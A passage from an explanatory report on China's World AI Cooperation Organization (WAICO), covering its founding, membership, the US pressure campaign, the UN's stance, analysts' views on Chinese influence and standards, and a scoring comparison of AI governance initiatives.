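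Without knowing the ratification threshold, one cannot rule out from the public accounts alone that the agreement entered into force when China ratified it. That would be very unusual, since a single state's ratification would have created an organization of 38 states. Guo's reference to a continuing preparatory process also suggests that this did not happen. Even if WAICO legally existed in November, China was not describing it as a working institution.

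China had nevertheless begun to attach benefits to membership. In October 2026, its commerce ministry offered easier technology exports to WAICO members, although no state had yet ratified the agreement. The ministry must have meant either the signatories or future members, but it is unclear which.

### The result against the aims of 2025

China has made the most progress on the headquarters. The founding agreement placed it in Shanghai, which had been only a tentative choice a month earlier. This does not mean an office has opened, and RCC still called the headquarters "planned" the day after the signing.

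China has kept its promise of open membership reasonably well. The founding members include democracies, monarchies and one-party states, as well as countries under heavy Western sanctions, and Guo repeated in November that China wanted more countries to join. Whether members will be equal, as Ma promised, depends on the rules for voting and funding.

Capacity building has become a higher priority. In 2025, Ma listed innovation and matching supply with demand first. Xinhua's July 2026 report puts help for developing countries first, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. This suits the countries that signed, most of which have little AI industry of their own. China has made the only concrete commitments so far, and WAICO has not announced a training programme.

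Matching suppliers with customers is now the second priority. Xinhua connects it with industrial cooperation, shared open-source projects and versions of China's "AI Plus" programme adapted to each country. WAICO has not announced any projects in this area either. Because the members include so few other suppliers, this work would at first bring business mostly to Chinese companies, although Russia and others could also use it to find customers.

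China has made the least progress toward common rules. WAICO's functions include technical standards, and 38 states could agree on some of these fairly quickly, such as how AI systems exchange data. But Ma's goal was a global framework with broad agreement, and neither the United States nor any EU member has joined. Companies that sell in those markets would have to follow the rules there whatever WAICO decided. The assurance that members will face no unnecessary constraints also makes it harder for the states that did sign to agree on demanding rules.

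WAICO's relationship with the United Nations still consists mostly of stated intentions. According to Xinhua, WAICO is committed to supporting the UN and carrying out the Global Digital Compact, and the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. But WAICO is outside the UN system, and UN member states do not automatically belong to it. Xinhua wrote that the members would explore cooperation with the UN "in future", so as of July 2026 the two had not yet agreed on how to divide the work.

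## How have other governments and analysts responded?

Public support for WAICO has come mainly from China and countries that signed its founding agreement. The United States has gone furthest in opposing it. In August 2026, US officials were drafting a letter that would make partners choose between WAICO and an American initiative. UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised WAICO in Shanghai but did not ask any country to join. Independent researchers mostly expect China to gain influence through it, though they disagree about how.

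### Reactions in 2025

In 2025 governments had little more than Li's speech and Ma's outline to respond to. Chinese state media backed the idea at once. Xu (2025), a commentator for CGTN, called it a "pivotal step" four days after Li's speech. Outside China, editors at the science journal Nature wrote that such a body was in all countries' interests and that governments should "get on board" (reprinted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*), but no G7 government has done so.

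India was cautious from the start. Unnamed Indian officials spoke to reporters shortly before Prime Minister Narendra Modi was due in China for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security and economic group. They said India might endorse a summit declaration welcoming WAICO but would not commit to joining, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. Drishti IAS's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* summarizes an Indian Express article from that November that urged India to be "vigilant" about WAICO.

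The United States has objected to international bodies governing AI in general. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, 2025). He repeated the point in New Delhi in February 2026. Yet the United States signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, as did China, the EU and every G7 country, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The Trump administration evidently accepts some joint statements on AI but rejects international authority over the technology. WAICO has no known enforcement powers, so this objection does not fit it well.

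### What signatories hope to gain

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, endorsed WAICO at WAIC on 17 July 2026. According to the state news agency Xinhua, he appreciated China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution shaping global AI. He supported it partly because he wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, from semiconductors to ethics, and saw a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global. He also proposed a "digital bridge" with China under the Belt and Road programme. Together with the regional office he offered to host, this would make Kazakhstan a centre for AI cooperation in Central Asia.

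Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Coverage in Oman was more general. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) described WAICO's purpose as stronger international cooperation and governance, which is also how China describes it. The signatures of Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia do not by themselves show what each government expects to gain.

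Some researchers and officials at the conference were also enthusiastic. In CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), they spoke to the state broadcaster, and Fudan University's AI governance center selected their remarks, so the absence of criticism means little. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who heads an AI center in Kenya, expected faster progress because Kenyan and Chinese universities already belong to the same UN-supported training network. Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme hoped her agency would be invited, and noted that WAICO was so far "mainly between countries".

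### Did Guterres endorse WAICO?

Guterres attended the signing on 16 July and spoke at WAIC the next day. In the UN's text of the speech, *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026), he called the 2023 Initiative a "very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO its "natural development". He also called China's open-source strategy an "enormous global success".

Guterres then said that every nation needs a seat at the table. His next sentence identified the table as the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's report quotes the first sentence but not the second, which makes it look like he was recommending WAICO.

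Guterres's speech was friendly, but he did not endorse WAICO as the place to govern AI, and he gave it no role in the UN's work. He requested support for two initiatives: a UN-supported network for capacity building, to which more than 20 countries had nominated centres, and a future Global Fund for AI. Both would help developing countries, as WAICO is meant to.

Chinese accounts of Guterres's role vary. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) mentions only that he came to "witness" the signing. On the same day, ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that Guterres and three national leaders had "extended warm congratulations" on the ceremony and echoed Xi's proposals, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). The UN's text of Guterres's speech contains no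 congratulations on the signing. A Secretary-General cannot commit the UN's member states to another organization.

### American pressure on partners

According to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a June declaration of shared aims with the United States. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report. In the draft, American officials write that a country cannot combine joining the US-led Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

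The draft does not name China or WAICO, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. The State Department declined to comment. The draft was still unsent when WAICO reached 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, so it is evidence of what American officials were considering, not yet of settled policy.

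Kazakhstan would have the most to lose because it belongs to both initiatives. The United States had welcomed it to Pax Silica in June for its critical minerals. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicizing technology would "stifle global AI advances". Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Global Times, a state newspaper, that Washington was drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market.

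The two governments still cooperate in other forums. On 2 September, innovation ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed on a statement about emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, but China's agreement makes it a weak example of a rival bloc.

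### Other governments outside WAICO

Singapore has stated its position on WAICO most directly. Its digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that the country had been invited to take part and would consider it. The ministry added that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, so accepting the invitation would conflict with the American draft letter.

British ministers described their preferred forums shortly before the signing. On 4 June 2026 one told the House of Lords that the United Kingdom had led on the UN panel and dialogue and on the Council of Europe's AI convention (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 23 June a minister listed the AI summits, the G7, the UN and national AI security institutes, and nobody in that debate mentioned WAICO (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After the signing, UK Parliament (2026) listed a question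 for 22 July about Xi's call for "extensive international cooperation" on AI.

The EU joined Pax Silica in June, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports that Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, stressed the importance of multilateral engagement at the UN dialogue in Geneva in July. The EU does not appear to have issued a statement on WAICO.

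Japan is also a founder of Pax Silica. It endorsed the Delhi Declaration and joined the G20 ministers' statement, both alongside China. These decisions show where Japan cooperates on AI, but they don't establish its position on WAICO.

India's government does not appear to have officially explained why it did not sign. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* suggests that tensions with China were a reason, but this is the magazine's interpretation. India did send a junior foreign minister to the Geneva dialogue. Its foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue as a chance to complement other international, regional and national efforts, according to IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

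### WAICO and the UN's "main channel"

China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance but founded WAICO outside it. On 17 July, a journalist asked Lin Jian how WAICO was related to the UN. Lin replied that China was committed to AI governance under the UN framework and supported the Global Digital Compact, but did not explain how the two organizations would divide the work.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions led by China. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Caster argues that China also works inside the UN, where it prefers government-controlled processes to those that include companies and civil society.

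But an organization outside the UN can still work through the UN. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, expects China to build a preliminary consensus in WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, similarly expects WAICO to give China a "standing constituency" for its UN positions. If they are right, the UN would remain the main channel, and China would have more allies there. This is compatible with the Action Plan but would hardly reassure governments that want to limit Chinese influence at the UN.

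### Influence over standards and exports

Basu describes two connected ways China could gain influence. Training and infrastructure projects bring Chinese technology into other countries, while diplomacy makes state control of that technology more acceptable. For example, a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever it runs. Blablová thinks norms may spread mainly through such products and less through formal documents. If so, WAICO could matter without its members ever agreeing on common rules.

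Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in India shares Yao's concern about dependence on foreign technology. Bajaj told Outlook Business that WAICO could quickly give developing countries new technical capabilities, but warned of "algorithmic lock-in", meaning they could find it hard to switch suppliers. Bajaj wants members to insist on real technology transfer, open models and rights over their own data.

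Guangming Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, defended WAICO on 15 November as a stage open to all countries, in contrast to the "digital high walls" that others were building. China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute makes a similar case in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, contrasting "non-discriminatory" Chinese models with American export controls. China's draft export controls of October 2026 have since weakened that contrast.

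There are better reasons to doubt the strongest claims about Chinese influence. Basu notes that governments have adopted internet controls mainly for domestic reasons, and that many buy Chinese products because they are cheaper. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that open models are hard to sell at a profit because anyone can run them. A government that has downloaded such a model can also keep using it without the Chinese developer, which it could not do with a cloud service.

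Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that China's diplomacy would have little effect without models that people want to use. It gives the example of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that ranked among the top three on one performance index in August. Restrictions on foreign access to such models would therefore reduce China's influence.

### Overlap with existing bodies

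Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, examined whether WAICO would duplicate what already exists. The researchers, who work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, compared 15 AI initiatives, including WAICO. They rated how strongly each one emphasizes certain principles and combined the ratings into a score:

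orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organization combines membership open to every state, no test of political values and a focus on development. But the gap is narrower than they suggest. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scored +1, half a point below China's 2023 Initiative, which they put in the same category as WAICO.

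Even with a distinctive position, WAICO could duplicate other bodies' work. The International Telecommunication Union already helps poorer countries with digital technology, and the UN's new network and proposed fund would help them with AI. Guey and colleagues reply that the ITU is a technical agency and that WAICO would have a more general purpose. Blablová is more sceptical and thinks WAICO mostly looks like a "container" for projects that China already runs with individual countries. Bringing those projects together could still be useful, but only if WAICO added money or staff.

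On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes promises of outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. China and the United States did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Ma's goal of a global framework did not include independent oversight.

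### Development and safety

The formula used by Guey and colleagues subtracts safety from development, so an organization that took both very seriously would score near the middle. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the criticism that WAICO neglects safety. Their separate ratings for development are more informative. None of the eight Western and like-minded initiatives makes development a central goal, while six of the other seven do. Supporters of WAICO can fairly answer that it addresses a problem Western governments have treated as secondary.

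Safety still matters for WAICO's members. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. Countries that adopt these models also take on their weaknesses. Blablová suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing. China is the only founding member with companies near the front of the field, so such tests would apply mostly to Chinese models. The tests' value would depend on whether China let other members examine the models.

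Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems in his July speech. Chatham House cautions that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A system under firm state control can still be unsafe for its users, so members would need to test for control and safety separately.

### How earlier expectations turned out

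| When | Expectation | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Indian officials: India would support dialogue but not commit to joining (Outlook Business) | India has not signed |
| May 2026 | Developing countries were unlikely to align fully with China's vision (Basu) | Many signed, but this does not show full alignment |
| June 2026 | Most members would be developing countries (Guey and colleagues) | Correct |
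| June 2026 | Membership would have no political conditions (Guey and colleagues) | No known condition |
| June 2026 | Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies (Guey and colleagues) | Largely correct: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both |
| August 2026 | China planned to expand membership "vastly", according to a Chinese official (Chatham House) | 38 members, one more than at the end of July |

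Basu also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. That assessment was out of date within two months, when 29 states signed. Guey and colleagues were more accurate, but they wrote only a month before the ceremony, when reports about the invited countries were already circulating. Their forecast about the Global Partnership was the riskiest of the three. The overlap in membership shows that some governments see no need to choose between Chinese and Western forums.
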